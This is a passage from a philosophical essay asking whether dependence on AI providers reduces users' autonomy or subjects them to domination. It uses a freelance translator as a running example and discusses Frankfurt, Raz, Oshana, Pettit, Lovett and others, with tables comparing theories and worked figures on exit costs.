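The translator could wholeheartedly endorse her reliance on the service even though she can no longer earn a living translating by hand and has no say over it. Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman examine her relation to her own motives. Raz also considers what options she has, and Oshana considers who determines them.

Part of the dispute is about words. Many philosophers use "freedom" for the ability to act, including having the necessary resources, and reserve "autonomy" for the independence of the desires behind the action. A follower of Frankfurt can therefore agree with Raz about every fact of the case and still say that the translator has lost freedom but kept her autonomy.

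But the choice of word matters, because respect for autonomy is one of the main reasons for not overruling people for their own good. If contented users of AI lack autonomy, officials have one less reason not to restrict their use. Narayan resists describing women in restrictive communities as "compliant dupes of patriarchy" for a similar reason. Oshana's account is better for criticizing the translator's situation, but Frankfurt's is a safer guide to how others may treat her, so it would be reasonable to use each account for that purpose.

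### Preferences that adapt to what is left

The translator's endorsement counts for less if she arrived at it because nothing else was available. The standard illustration is Jon Elster's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides he never wanted them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. Unlike learning, it happens unconsciously, and it spares the fox the discomfort of wanting what he can't have.

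Suppose clients stop paying for careful translation by hand, and a year later a translator says she never much enjoyed it. She may have discovered something true about herself, or she may have stopped wanting what she could no longer get, and she could find it hard to tell which. Offering her the old work at the old rate would be a fair test if her unaided skill had not declined, but clients are unlikely to make that offer.

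Martha Nussbaum describes a slower process, in which people want what a lifetime of habit has taught them to expect. Her example is Vasanti, a poor woman in India who regarded her husband's violence as part of a woman's lot. Using software is not comparable to that, but habit could also matter for translators who trained with a model from their first lesson. They never preferred working without one, so they have no earlier preference to give up, and their case fits Nussbaum's account rather than Elster's.

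Some philosophers treat adaptive preferences as the clearest examples of non-autonomous preferences. Marilyn Friedman disagrees, because even a woman who stays with an abusive partner may have reflected on her situation and rejected the alternatives. Andrea Westlund proposes that people can be committed to norms that subordinate them and still be autonomous, provided they are answerable to others for the commitment. On this proposal, a translator who can tell a sceptical colleague what she gave up for the model, and why she thinks it was worth it, would probably count as autonomous. The proposal does not require a view about which preferences are good, though it may favour articulate people.

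### Less autonomy in a task, more in a life

A person can govern herself in one part of life and not in another. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call self-government within one field of activity domain-specific autonomy, and they say it consists of competence and authenticity in that field. Their paper, *Autonomy by Design*, examines what happens to this autonomy when people such as doctors, judges and drivers use an AI system's output to make their own decisions.

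Their first worry about competence is that users of AI systems mostly get no sign when the systems fail. A radiologist, by contrast, can see that a patient has not held his breath during a scan and knows that the image will be poor. Pilots learn what each warning light means and how to respond. The translator could spot the mistakes of older software at a glance because the sentences were clumsy, but a fluent mistranslation looks like a correct sentence. She has to check everything, which uses up the hours she saved, or check selectively without knowing where to look. As a result, she can no longer reliably tell when she is doing well. Skills may also fade as people use them less.

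Authenticity is at risk when a person's values change without her noticing. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values authentic, so Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimal condition, which is that she must be able to become aware of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it suits her. They cite an experiment in which people wrote about social media with the help of a biased writing assistant. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it did not. The translator might similarly absorb a taste for smooth, even prose from thousands of drafts, and come to see a rough but faithful sentence as bad translation.

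People have always picked up tastes without noticing, though, often from their teachers. If every unnoticed change made a value inauthentic, few translators would have an authentic style. The condition is more plausible if it requires only that a translator could find out about the change. AI may differ from a teacher here, because a student hears other teachers disagree with her own, while a translator would have less to compare her taste with if most translators used the same few models.

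Buijsman and his co-authors do not think every loss of autonomy is bad. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may have nothing to regret if he produces better programs with an AI assistant than he did alone. Giving up autonomy in a task often gives people more autonomy over their larger goals. If the translator leaves first drafts of instruction manuals to AI and spends the time on a novel she has always wanted to translate, she directs more of her life than before. Buijsman and his co-authors worry more about people giving up control over decisions or values than about people losing a skill such as mental arithmetic.

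The programmer's new ability depends partly on the company that supplies the assistant, and he has it only while the company keeps supplying it. Judging the exchange only by what he can do today leaves out how hard it would be for him to leave the provider.

How people use a system also affects what they lose. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system read the scans independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and a warning from either was enough to call the patient back. Screening found more cancers with less work, and the radiologist went on reading scans as before. The translator could similarly write her own version first and then use the model to look for errors. She might come to rely on the model heavily without losing the ability to translate.

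An American system called NarxCare illustrates the opposite case. It estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may have an addiction. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can become known as overprescribers and may lose their licences. Such a doctor can keep all her skills and values and still have little real choice, because of how other people use the software's output. Oshana's account explains more easily than Frankfurt's why this is a loss.

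### A slow surrender?

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects many small handovers of decisions to AI to add up to a general decline in autonomy, even if AI works in people's best interests. As AI systems become better at making decisions, people who insist on deciding for themselves will get worse results. People will therefore hand over more decisions, lose the ability to decide through lack of practice, and then have a further reason to hand over the rest. Institutions will come to trust AI systems and resist human decisions.

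Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers incapable. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule. Krook thinks her distress shows what is wrong with having someone else run one's life, even if that person makes good decisions.

Krook also challenges the argument that handing over decisions is good for people. Insurance data for Waymo's driverless cars showed 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Krook then imagines a car designed to put safety so far above everything else that it won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night. The added safety then restricts how she lives.

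The analogy with conservatorship is weaker than it looks, because a court imposed Spears's guardian on her and she wanted him removed, whereas the translator can ignore the model's suggestion and type her own sentence. Krook is too quick to treat advice that would be foolish to reject as control that a person cannot reject. He also assumes that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, which leaves little for the argument to prove. He explains autonomy partly through Frankfurt's second-order desires, but a person who wholeheartedly wants to follow an AI system's advice could satisfy Frankfurt's test. Krook needs an account closer to Oshana's to reach his conclusion.

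His argument is strongest when applied to institutions. Suppose insurers charged human drivers ten times as much as owners of driverless cars. Driving would still be legal, but only the rich could afford it. If the same happened in lending, hiring and medicine, people would still have the right to decide for themselves, but it would be too expensive to use.

Krook agrees with Buijsman's team that people lose some autonomy when they hand over a task, but they differ on what happens to the time and attention this frees. Buijsman's team takes the more hopeful view that people hand over means and spend more effort on ends. Krook expects people to hand over the ends as well, and points to dating apps that have explored letting chatbots or automatic matching choose for users. A translator who let a model choose her sentences, then her clients, and eventually her reasons for working would resemble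 Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who hardly forms any interests of her own and ranks those she has below her husband's. Some people already use chatbots for personal decisions, but Krook's evidence, mostly surveys and users' own reports, cannot establish that they will hand over their ends.

### Electricity, roads and doctors

People depend on electricity companies, roads and doctors without losing control of their lives. They would be less autonomous without them, since a person who spends her day fetching water and firewood has little time for projects of her own. If this dependence is harmless, dependence on an AI provider may be harmless too. The comparison below describes typical arrangements in rich countries.

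| | Electricity | Roads | Doctors | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Low; few homes can manage without the grid | Low | Fairly high; patients can often see someone else | Varies; easy for casual use, harder for systems built around one model |
| Public control | Regulators oversee supply and often prices | Public authorities own most roads | Licensing, professional duties and patient consent | General law and some newer AI rules; providers set most terms |
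| Breadth of use | Almost everything | Travel and deliveries | Health | A growing share of work, advice and services |
| Influence on the user's judgement | Almost none | Slight | Strong, but mostly about health | Possibly strong, on almost any subject |

The ease of replacing an AI model counts against the claim that depending on it reduces autonomy. The translator could probably switch models in a week, but she could not replace the power lines to her house. The breadth of her dependence alone doesn't set AI apart either, because electricity affects more of her life than software does.

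Public control matters more. A household can trust the power company partly because, in most places, the company may not disconnect someone for criticising it. Without such rules, the household's dependence would reduce its autonomy on Oshana's account, even if the supply were never interrupted. Philip Pettit, quoted in McBride's *Freedom as non-domination* (2015), thinks that self-mastery means little while another person holds such power. The comparison with utilities therefore partly supports the people it was meant to answer, since it is a reason to think that dependence is harmless only under the right rules.

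AI differs most from electricity in its influence on judgement, because a model suggests what a translator should write, while electricity only powers her lamp. Doctors also influence judgement, and patients often cannot check their advice, but doctors owe duties to their patients, advise on a limited subject and need consent before treatment. Buijsman and his co-authors make a similar point about therapists, who have a duty to help patients recover their autonomy after a period of dependence. A company that earns more when people come back has no such duty built into its business.

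Some uses of AI are nevertheless much like a utility. Few people mind that calculators have weakened their mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and their serious errors are easy to spot. Using a model to transcribe speech or look up a technical term is similar. The objection holds for these uses, and it refutes any claim that dependence by its nature reduces autonomy. It does not hold for a service that advises people on much of their lives, makes errors that are hard to spot and is accountable mainly to its owner.

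### When each account finds a loss

A change that protects autonomy under one theory may not protect it under another. For example, a law against sudden disconnection would give the translator more control over her circumstances, but it would not affect a taste she had acquired without knowing it.

| Account | Dependence reduces autonomy when | What would restore it for the translator |
|---|---|---|
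| Frankfurt | she relies on the model against her own settled wishes | Breaking the habit, or coming to endorse it |
| Dworkin and Christman | her approval comes from deception, manipulation or a process she would have resisted | Honest information and a real chance to reconsider |
| Raz | her remaining options are too few or too trivial, or someone coerces or manipulates her | Other worthwhile ways to earn a living; an end to the pressure |
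| Oshana | others control matters important to the direction of her life | Enforceable rights against the provider, or an exit she can afford |
| Buijsman and colleagues, within one field | she can't tell when the model fails, loses skills her decisions need, or takes on values unawares | Warnings of likely errors, regular unaided work, and prompts to reflect |

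## Argument: does a provider dominate those who depend on it?

Enforceable rights against the provider would give the translator more autonomy on Oshana's account. Republican philosophers, named for the Roman republic rather than any modern party, hold that such rights matter because domination is itself a loss of freedom. If they are right, the translator may already have lost some freedom even when the model works, the price is fair and nobody at the company has heard of her.

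### The kindly master

One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so at will and with impunity, and can do so in choices that the other is in a position to make. Pettit set out these three conditions in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), as quoted in Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025).

The standard illustration is a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be freer than one with a cruel master. A slave would also grow freer as he learned to read his master's moods and stay in favour, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out. Republicans reply that these slaves are better off but no freer, because the law still lets their masters do as they please.

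Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares a free choice to a set of open doors that no doorkeeper can shut. An employer who can legally fire staff at will is such a doorkeeper, even if he is indulgent, because his staff can do as they like only while he lets them. Pettit holds that adding a burden to an option replaces it with a different option. He also treats domination as a matter of degree, which varies with whether the power lasts or depends on a lucky moment, and with how difficult or dangerous it would be for its holder to use.

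### What leaving would cost

Frank Lovett, another republican, gave dependence a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he held in earlier work that domination requires one party to depend on the relationship, the other to have more power within it, and that power to be arbitrary. He measured dependence by exit cost. A worker who can easily find an equally good job depends little on her boss, probably too little for the boss to dominate her.

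The translator earns 2,400 a month from her work with the model, so if changing providers took her a week, her exit cost would be about 600, or 50 a month over a year. The provider could therefore raise her subscription by nearly 50 a month, and switching would still not save her money within the year. If she could move her glossaries and past work in an afternoon, at a cost of 60, the provider could raise it by only 5 a month before switching paid off in that time.

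Exit cost limits a price rise in this way, but not a suspension. If a provider closes her account, she has to pay the whole 600 at once, whether or not she wanted to leave.

Lovett later dropped the requirement of unequal power because of an argument by Andreas Schmidt. Two evenly matched gunslingers can each kill the other at any moment, so each seems to dominate the other even though neither is stronger. Other philosophers reply that the gunslingers are merely in danger, and that domination always involves an inferior. This disagreement matters little for the translator, whose business the provider would never miss, but it matters for large companies that rely on each other.

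### A provider's powers, one by one

The provider can close the translator's account in seconds, which would remove her option of taking on work at the rate clients now pay. It therefore has the capacity to interfere in a choice that she could otherwise make. It can do so at will if the contract permits closure for any reason, or for breaches that the provider alone judges. It can do so with impunity if she has nowhere to appeal, or if suing would cost more than she stands to recover.

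Price rises are harder to classify. The translator can still use the model, but at a price she would not have chosen, which fits Pettit's description of replacing an option. Yet all shops sometimes raise their prices. The classification depends on what we compare the new situation with, as a dispute between Niko Kolodny and Elena Icardi shows. Kolodny imagines a boss who tells an employee to wash the boss's car or lose the job. He thinks the boss does not interfere in Pettit's sense, because the employee is left no worse off than he is entitled to expect from the boss. Kolodny concludes that Pettit's definition is too narrow. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, replies that the boss has made a threat, since until he spoke the employee could keep the job without washing the car.

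Every price rise counts as interference if we compare a customer's new terms with her previous ones. We could instead compare them with what she is entitled to, but then a provider could keep its conduct from counting as interference by writing a contract that entitles her to very little. Pettit's view helps somewhat, because he holds that an offer a person cannot refuse reduces her freedom as a penalty would. On this view, a higher price is an ordinary offer to a customer who can go elsewhere, and becomes more like a penalty as it becomes harder for her to leave.

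Tom O'Shea, who writes on medical care, argues that people can dominate others by having the power to withhold help. Someone who cannot travel alone, for example, is at the mercy of whoever decides whether to drive him. A baker who stops selling rye bread doesn't interfere with his customers, but a business that has built all its software around one model is more like the person who needs a driver. Pettit requires interference to be more or less intentional, though, and the company may not have considered the business when it retired the model. Whether the company dominates the business therefore also depends on how much intent matters.

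When a provider changes how its model behaves, it replaces one service with another. If it doesn't announce the change, it also misrepresents what users are buying. Suppose an update makes the model soften insults in dialogue. A translator of crime novels who uses the model might take months to notice, and she couldn't complain until then. A provider therefore has the most impunity when users can't tell that anything has changed.

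The power to set terms of use differs from the provider's other powers because it covers the rules for using them. Henry Richardson thinks domination consists in the unauthorised power to change other people's rights and duties. A provider can change its users' duties if a court will enforce its terms. A neighbour who might slash someone's tyres does not dominate her, on Richardson's view, because he cannot change what she is obliged to do.

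The table assumes an ordinary customer on standard terms, in a country with consumer and competition law.

| Power | What it does to her options | What constrains it | Her control over the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Removes one | The contract, if a claim is worth bringing | Slight, since the provider drafted the contract |
| Raise the price | Replaces one with a costlier version | Rival providers | Some, because she can leave |
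| Retire the model | Removes one for every user | Notice periods; fear of losing big customers | Slight; big customers have more |
| Change its behaviour | Replaces one, or misrepresents it | Reputation; law against misleading customers | Slight, and none until she notices |
| Set the terms of use | Changes what she may do with all of them | Consumer and competition law | A share, as a voter |

### Constraint and control

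Republicans disagree about whether constraints of this kind are enough. Lovett's earlier view was that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules known to everyone reliably control it, whoever wrote them. He imagined a ruling group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but its members can no longer do whatever they like, and Lovett thought this reduced domination even if the society remained oppressive. Pettit requires that the people subject to the power control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice, however much she pleads. Bob restricts her choices but does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions. A translator who set her own daily limit on using the model would be in Andrea's position when the limit locked her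 out.

Suppose the provider publishes detailed terms and pays an outside arbitrator to apply them. Lovett could count this as an improvement. Pettit could reply that the provider still writes the rules and the translator has no say in them. They disagree less in practice, because Lovett also requires constraints to hold up when circumstances change. Terms that the provider may rewrite at a month's notice fail his standard too.

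Republican theorists deny that a provider's promise to treat customers fairly reduces domination at all, since the provider can drop the promise. Reputation is a better check because it depends on other people, but it protects customers unequally. A newspaper that loses its account can publicize the loss the same day. A freelance translator who loses hers can post a complaint, but readers may side with the provider if she was translating extremist pamphlets, even for a court case.

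### What work on AI adds

Hamilton applies Pettit's conditions to advertising and social media algorithms. He argues that these shape what people do and think, and that users have little power in return over them or the companies behind them. States struggle to supply that power because the companies operate across borders and change their products faster than regulators can respond. His example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring who uses a private browser window in case advertisements on other devices give away the surprise. He changes his behaviour although nobody has interfered with him. This is a weak example of unfreedom, though, because the precaution takes only a few seconds. Lovett's emphasis on exit cost explains why a benefits claimant who must use one system has a much more serious complaint.

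Maas's doctoral dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), is closer to the translator's case. It deals with AI systems in sectors such as health care and public administration, and distinguishes those who shape a system from those it affects. Maas argues that the shapers dominate for three reasons: they make the important decisions; the systems are so opaque that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for what the systems do; and existing social structures strengthen the developers while weakening people's ability to challenge them. Maas proposes designing for non-domination, which means treating freedom from uncontrolled power as a requirement from the start.

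Maas doubts that better software alone could meet that requirement. Explaining why a system rejected a patient's claim does little for the patient if nobody has to reconsider the decision. A workshop for users also does little for them if the developer is free to ignore what they say. Maas therefore also considers law, politics and the ownership of AI.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in "Rule by Automation" (2022) that algorithms could make people freer. Hamilton reports that they give three reasons: an algorithm has no will, so it cannot be a master; it leaves officials less discretion in applying the rules; and it is free of the moods, hunger and pride that sway human judgement. A translator whose account is under review, for example, might well prefer to have the case decided by a fixed rule than by an employee who may be tired.

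The argument shows only that the software itself is not the dominator. The people who chose the threshold at which it closes an account could still be, since they can change that threshold tomorrow. Sparks and Jayaram recognise this in their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide on loans. Customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and the bank's officials must answer equally to all citizens, or else the algorithm may simply pass on the will of its makers. They claim that automation could reduce domination under the right conditions. A provider that automates its decisions and hears no appeals does not meet those conditions. Warehouse workers whose hours and dismissals depend on software are in much the same position because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically have no way to contest the decisions.

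### If she can leave, does she have a master?

Some republicans put more trust in markets than in appeals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Robert Taylor, whose book *Exit Left* appeared in 2017, for the view that well-ordered markets may reduce domination. The case for relying on exit is that a customer who can leave without losing anything has no reason to flatter anyone, and needs neither a lawyer nor a seat on a committee to protect herself. Kolodny also lists the chance to escape among the things that make a hierarchy less objectionable.

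One reply is that moving to a rival only gives the translator a new provider with the same power to cut her off. Labour republicans in the nineteenth century made a similar point about workers who owned no land or tools, and so could choose their boss but had to have one. The reply is weaker than it sounds for software, because if twenty independent companies offered equally good models and she could switch in an afternoon, losing any one of them would be a nuisance. She would be in real trouble only if they all shut her out, for instance because they shared a blacklist or all rented computers from the same firm.

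More importantly, only the account holder can leave a provider. The translator can change her own software, but the recruitment platform and the benefits office chose their model without her. She could try another recruiter but not another benefits office, so no amount of competition between providers gives her a way out of that relationship.

The ability to leave a provider also depends on support from outside the market. In the example, her cost of leaving fell from 600 to 60 because she could take her glossaries with her, and a provider that profits from keeping her has a reason to make that difficult. If a law requires providers to hand over a customer's files in a usable form, the market protects her partly because of that law.

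### Does the test find domination everywhere?

Many people could harm the translator if they chose to. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's theory would therefore make everyone unfree. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere alone, though any two can together. In one version, one master is ready to attack but the other two refuse to join in, so the slave is plainly at the mercy of those two. In another, all three are benevolent. Simpson thinks the slave is still dominated, because he does as he likes only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay on good terms with them.

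The difficulty is clearer in a more realistic case. A Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the Indian caste system, draws water from a village well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and armed, and could fight off any one attacker. The villagers have all sincerely given up their belief in caste, so he uses the well without thinking about danger. But only their consciences stop them from combining against him, and Pettit does not accept conscience as a safeguard. Any protection would have to come from other people, who could also combine against him.

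Pettit might answer with a test that Kolodny devised without endorsing. On this test, an agent has power over someone if and only if the agent's decision to interfere would result in interference while everyone else's will stayed fixed. No single villager meets this condition, so none dominates the man at the well. Simpson objects that this answer is not enough for Pettit, who relies on citizens to restrain their government together even when no organisation unites them. If citizens have that joint power, Simpson argues, they also have joint power over any individual.

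Lovett tries to separate real threats from imaginary ones by asking whether a group is ready to act. Students could in theory drive their professor out of the lecture hall, but a student who charged the lectern could not expect the others to follow. By contrast, when a homeless man enters an expensive restaurant, the diners and staff can count on one another to remove him. Dorothea Gädeke argues that a mugger with a momentary advantage dominates his victim only if lasting structural inequalities between them underlie the attack. These replies make the theory more plausible, though neither gives a sharp boundary.

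The objection does not excuse AI providers, because they meet even Kolodny's narrow test. The company can close the translator's account whenever it decides to, without help from anyone she could appeal to. The test gives a different result further down the supply chain. A chip designer could do little to stop her translating, since its processors are already running in someone else's data centre. A cloud company could shut down the model she uses, but only by cutting off every other user as well. So these firms may have great power over the provider but hardly any over her in particular.

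Simpson concludes that freedom requires some reliance on other people's civic virtue. Even if he is right, the number of people who would have to behave badly still matters. The man at the well is in danger only if several neighbours change their minds, whereas a board of directors can withdraw a service from all its customers with one vote.

### Possible or probable interference

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer suspect that talk of domination is a roundabout way of talking about security. On their view, the translator should be concerned with how likely the provider is to interfere, and how badly. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who is strong enough to rule a community but has no wish to, and who lives alone on a nearby hill. Pettit's test seems to imply that the villagers are unfree, although their lives go on exactly as they would if the giant did not exist.

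The translator could choose between two hypothetical providers. Provider A wrongly closes one account in 1,000 each year and hears no appeals, so a victim loses the full 600. Provider B wrongly closes one in 100, but an independent reviewer restores the account within a working day, so a victim loses 120. The translator's expected loss is 0.60 a year with A and 1.20 with B. If only probable harm matters, she should choose A, but by republican standards A has more power over her.

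Pettit replies that we can make interference unlikely either by improving the master's character or by reducing his power, but only reducing his power makes him less of a master. Provider A's low error rate reflects its present policy, which it can change. Maas cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who make the same point about large technology companies. They compare these companies' power to a loaded gun left on a table, where the wrong person could pick it up.

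Carter and Kramer could accept this and include the risk of a new policy in the calculation. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a new owner takes over A and closes one account in ten. The expected loss with A then rises to about 1.79, and B becomes the safer choice. Once the estimate covers changes of owner, policy and law, the two views recommend much the same safeguards. They still differ over the giant, but few companies resemble him.

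But such estimates are hard to make, and the company with the best information has an interest in a low figure. It is easier to find out whether an independent reviewer exists. A count of closed accounts would also miss what people do to avoid closure. Pettit's rule of thumb is that free people can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The translator might turn down a court's request to translate threats, in case the software mistakes them for her own. The owner of a small firm that depends on the provider might keep her criticism of it to herself.

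How likely a power is to be used against particular people affects who suffers most from it. Ian Shapiro points out that Senator Joe McCarthy had the same power over Americans of the right and the left in the 1950s, but only the left had much reason to fear him. Similarly, a provider may have the power to suspend any translator's account, but someone who translates dissident writers may have more reason to fear it than someone who translates washing machine manuals.

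### Exit, contestation and voice

Exit protects customers best against high prices, because the provider loses money when they leave. It protects them poorly against suspension, because the provider has already decided to do without them. It also does little against unannounced changes, because customers don't leave over a change they haven't noticed.

Contestation means that people can challenge a decision and somebody must answer them. For governments, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three requirements: officials give reasons open to public debate, everyone has an equal opportunity to object, and impartial forums hear the objections. In the translator's case, this would mean a notice naming the rule she is supposed to have broken and a reviewer whom the provider cannot overrule. It would also help if she kept her access during the review, unless that might be dangerous. The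 provider may fairly worry that detailed reasons could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection, but it could show the evidence to the reviewer without publishing it.

An appeal can establish that the provider misapplied its rules, but it usually doesn't change them. For that, users need a say in making the rules, through elected representatives, a union of customers or a share in ownership. This comes closest to what Pettit means by control, but it is also the hardest to achieve. One user among millions has almost no influence over the outcome, just as a single citizen has little control over a large state. A majority of users might vote for cheaper service with fewer safeguards, which would leave the translator of dissident writers worse off. A council of customers would also exclude the benefits claimant, who is not a customer. She has a say only through the legislature, which can bind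 both the ministry and the provider.

### Which relations meet the test

The answers depend on contracts and exit costs, which differ between providers, so these verdicts hold only for the circumstances given.

| Relation | Does one party dominate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A casual user and a chatbot with equally good rivals | Hardly | She can leave in minutes and loses almost nothing |
| The translator and her provider, with no outside appeal | Yes, to a moderate degree | It can cost her a week's income at will |
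| The same, with portable files and independent review | Much less | Leaving is cheap and someone else can reverse a suspension |
| A small firm whose only product runs on one model | Yes, more strongly | A suspension or a change of terms could close the business |
| A large customer with a negotiated contract | Mostly not | It can claim damages, and the provider would miss its custom |
| A model developer and a cloud company that need each other | Disputed | Each could badly hurt the other, but neither is clearly inferior |
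| A benefits claimant and the provider behind a government assistant | Not directly, if the ministry can replace the model | The ministry decides her claim |

The small firm has the strongest complaint among the customers. If the translator loses the model, she can still work by hand for a lower income, whereas the firm may have nothing left to sell. Pettit's conditions concern the power that one party now has over another, so they can apply even to a firm owner who knowingly took a business risk, though some readers will feel less sympathy for her.

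The benefits claimant's position is the least settled. The ministry has more power over her than the provider does, but in a well-run state it must give reasons, hear appeals and answer to voters. She may also be able to phone an official instead. These protections work only while the ministry can act on them. If it could no longer run the service without one company's model, it might uphold her complaint and still be unable to change the system that caused it.

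## Argument: does it matter that no one intends the dependence?

No ministry plans to lose the ability to correct its own benefits system, and the translator did not plan to tie her income to one company. Someone could accept that providers hold a great deal of power over those who depend on them and still think that unintended dependence wrongs nobody. Whether that is right depends partly on what the provider intended, because it can intend some parts of the translator's situation and not others.

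### Four things a provider may or may not intend

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Her dependence | The provider makes glossaries hard to export so that customers will stay | She and thousands of others get used to a convenient tool |
| The power this gives the provider | It writes a right to close any account into its terms | Its rivals go bankrupt and its customers have nowhere else to go |
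| A particular interruption | A member of staff closes her account | A faulty update locks her out |
| The harm that follows | An employee with a grudge wants to ruin her | The member of staff takes her for a fraudster and knows nothing of her deadlines |

Whether a company intends its customers to depend on it is largely separate from whether it intends the harm that results. It may work hard to make customers dependent while sincerely hoping that the service never fails, or it may close an account on purpose without ever having thought about dependence. When a company says that nobody meant this to happen, that is usually true of the harm but may be false of the dependence.

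Pettit's version of republican theory requires intent only for interference, which must be more or less intentional, so a faulty update does not interfere with the translator. Domination depends on whether the provider could interfere if it chose to, however it gained that ability. Pettit notes that an employer who can dismiss staff at will dominates them just as much even if he wishes he did not have this power. Similarly, a provider whose rivals go bankrupt gains power over the translator without doing anything, and then dominates her as much as if it had driven them out of business.

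The holder of the power does have to know about it. Gädeke (2020) points out in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that on Pettit's account, a man who carries a gun in his bag without realising it dominates nobody. Likewise, a company does not yet dominate a hospital if it is about to delete an old model without knowing that the hospital's booking system runs on it. This may give companies a reason not to look, but the knowledge need not be detailed. According to the conference paper *Up Close and Personal*, Pettit accepts that the distant owners of a corporation can dominate workers whom they know only as numbers on a page. A provider that can see its own usage figures knows at least that much about the translator.

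### Which obstacles make a person unfree

Philosophers outside the republican tradition have long argued about which obstacles make a person unfree and which merely make her unable to do something. Brookes (2025), in *On Freedom and Constraints*, illustrates the problem with three cases in which a woman is kept from entering a building. In the first, a man jumps in front of her. In the second, he locked the door when he left, not knowing that she wanted to come in. In the third, a strong wind slams the door and breaks it. Nearly everyone agrees that the man who jumps in front of her makes her unfree, and most think that the wind only makes her unable to enter, but they disagree about the locked door.

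On the strictest view, only deliberate obstacles count as limits on freedom. Isaiah Berlin wrote of "deliberate interference" and quoted Rousseau's remark that ill will maddens people while the nature of things does not. Brookes doubts that Berlin held this view consistently, because elsewhere on the same page Berlin seems to require only that another person has acted. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees more explicitly defend a definition based on intention.

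Friedrich Hayek used the same idea to defend free markets. When someone is left poor by the choices of millions of people, none of whom intends the overall result, on his view that result restricts nobody's freedom. He would not say the same of a single monopolist who made someone poor. Hayek's argument closely fits the fall in the translator's rate for unaided work. Her clients and competitors together brought the rate down without aiming to, which on his view leaves her poorer but no less free. The argument does not cover everything her provider does, because the provider is one company with one set of terms and in that respect is more like the monopolist.

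David Miller, Stanley Benn and Kristján Kristjánsson hold that an obstacle restricts freedom when someone is morally responsible for it, which covers carelessness as well as malice. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, the sceptics about domination, count any obstacle that other people cause, whether or not anyone is to blame. Brookes would also count obstacles with natural causes, and he finds the same position in the work of Amartya Sen and Philippe Van Parijs.

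### One service failure under three views

Suppose the translator's provider goes down for three working days. With the model, she earns 2,400 a month over 20 working days, or 120 a day, so she loses 360 minus whatever she can earn translating by hand. Whether the failure restricts her freedom depends on what caused it and on which view of freedom one takes.

| Cause of the failure | Only deliberate obstacles count | Someone must be morally responsible | Any obstacle that people cause counts |
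|---|---|---|---|
| The company halts the service in her country to put pressure on the government | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer skips a routine test and installs a faulty update | No | Yes | Yes |
| The engineer takes every reasonable precaution, but a rare fault gets through | No | No | Yes |
| Lightning destroys equipment despite good protection | No | No | No |

She loses the same amount in every row. The intention view makes freedom depend on how people intend to treat one another, which explains why a suspension feels different from a storm. But it also implies that the careless engineer doesn't affect her freedom, even though he could easily have prevented the failure.

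The responsibility view deals better with him, but it needs a standard for what the provider owed the translator. If the contract promises that the service will work 99% of the time, it allows 3.65 days of failure a year, and a provider that stays within that limit has kept its word. A regulator might reasonably demand more. The translator and the provider would then be arguing about her freedom when they actually disagreed about the provider's duties.

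The causal view avoids that difficulty because it needs no theory of duty, but it implies that trivial cases count as unfreedom. A passenger who takes the last seat on a train makes the next person unfree to take it. Defenders can accept this, since they think freedom comes in degrees and fault is a separate question. But on their view, the translator proves very little by showing that the provider restricted her freedom.

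Pettit would say that an unplanned failure takes away the translator's capacity to make a choice but does not put that choice under anyone's control. He thinks a state must still protect people's capacity to make important choices against things such as ill health and lack of money. Some losses also make people easier to dominate. After several failures, for instance, the translator might have no savings left and have to accept whatever terms the provider offers next.

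### The indifferent dictator

Powerful people who don't care about others are a problem for the intention view. In *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator*, Hindriks (2016) defends the responsibility view by connecting freedom with respect. He agrees with Berlin that deliberate restrictions are disrespectful because they express ill will, but argues that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too.

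Suppose a dictator floods a valley to make a lake for his yacht, without considering whether anyone lives there, and the local farmers can no longer reach the market. If only deliberate obstacles reduce freedom, the farmers are as free as they were before, but they would be unfree if he had flooded the valley to spite them. It is hard to believe that they are still free just because he never thought about them.

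A provider may act like this dictator when it retires an old model without finding out who still uses it. No provider with millions of users can consider each of them individually, so respect can't require that. It could require the provider to check its records, give notice and ask users which functions would be hardest to replace. If the provider does all this and still retires the model, the translator may face the same bill, but she can't complain that it treated her as if she did not exist.

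Hindriks also disputes an argument for the intention view. Berlin noticed that a prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison, and Dowding and van Hees think this supports defining freedom by intention. Pettit accommodates Berlin's point without appealing to intention, by counting obstacles to every option, including options a person doesn't want. On this account, a translator who no longer wants to work by hand gains no freedom by losing that desire, whatever the provider intended.

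Someone who holds the causal view could accept everything Hindriks says about respect but deny that it concerns freedom. On this view, spite and indifference may insult the farmers to different degrees, but the same depth of water restricts their freedom equally in both cases.

### Domination that rests on social positions

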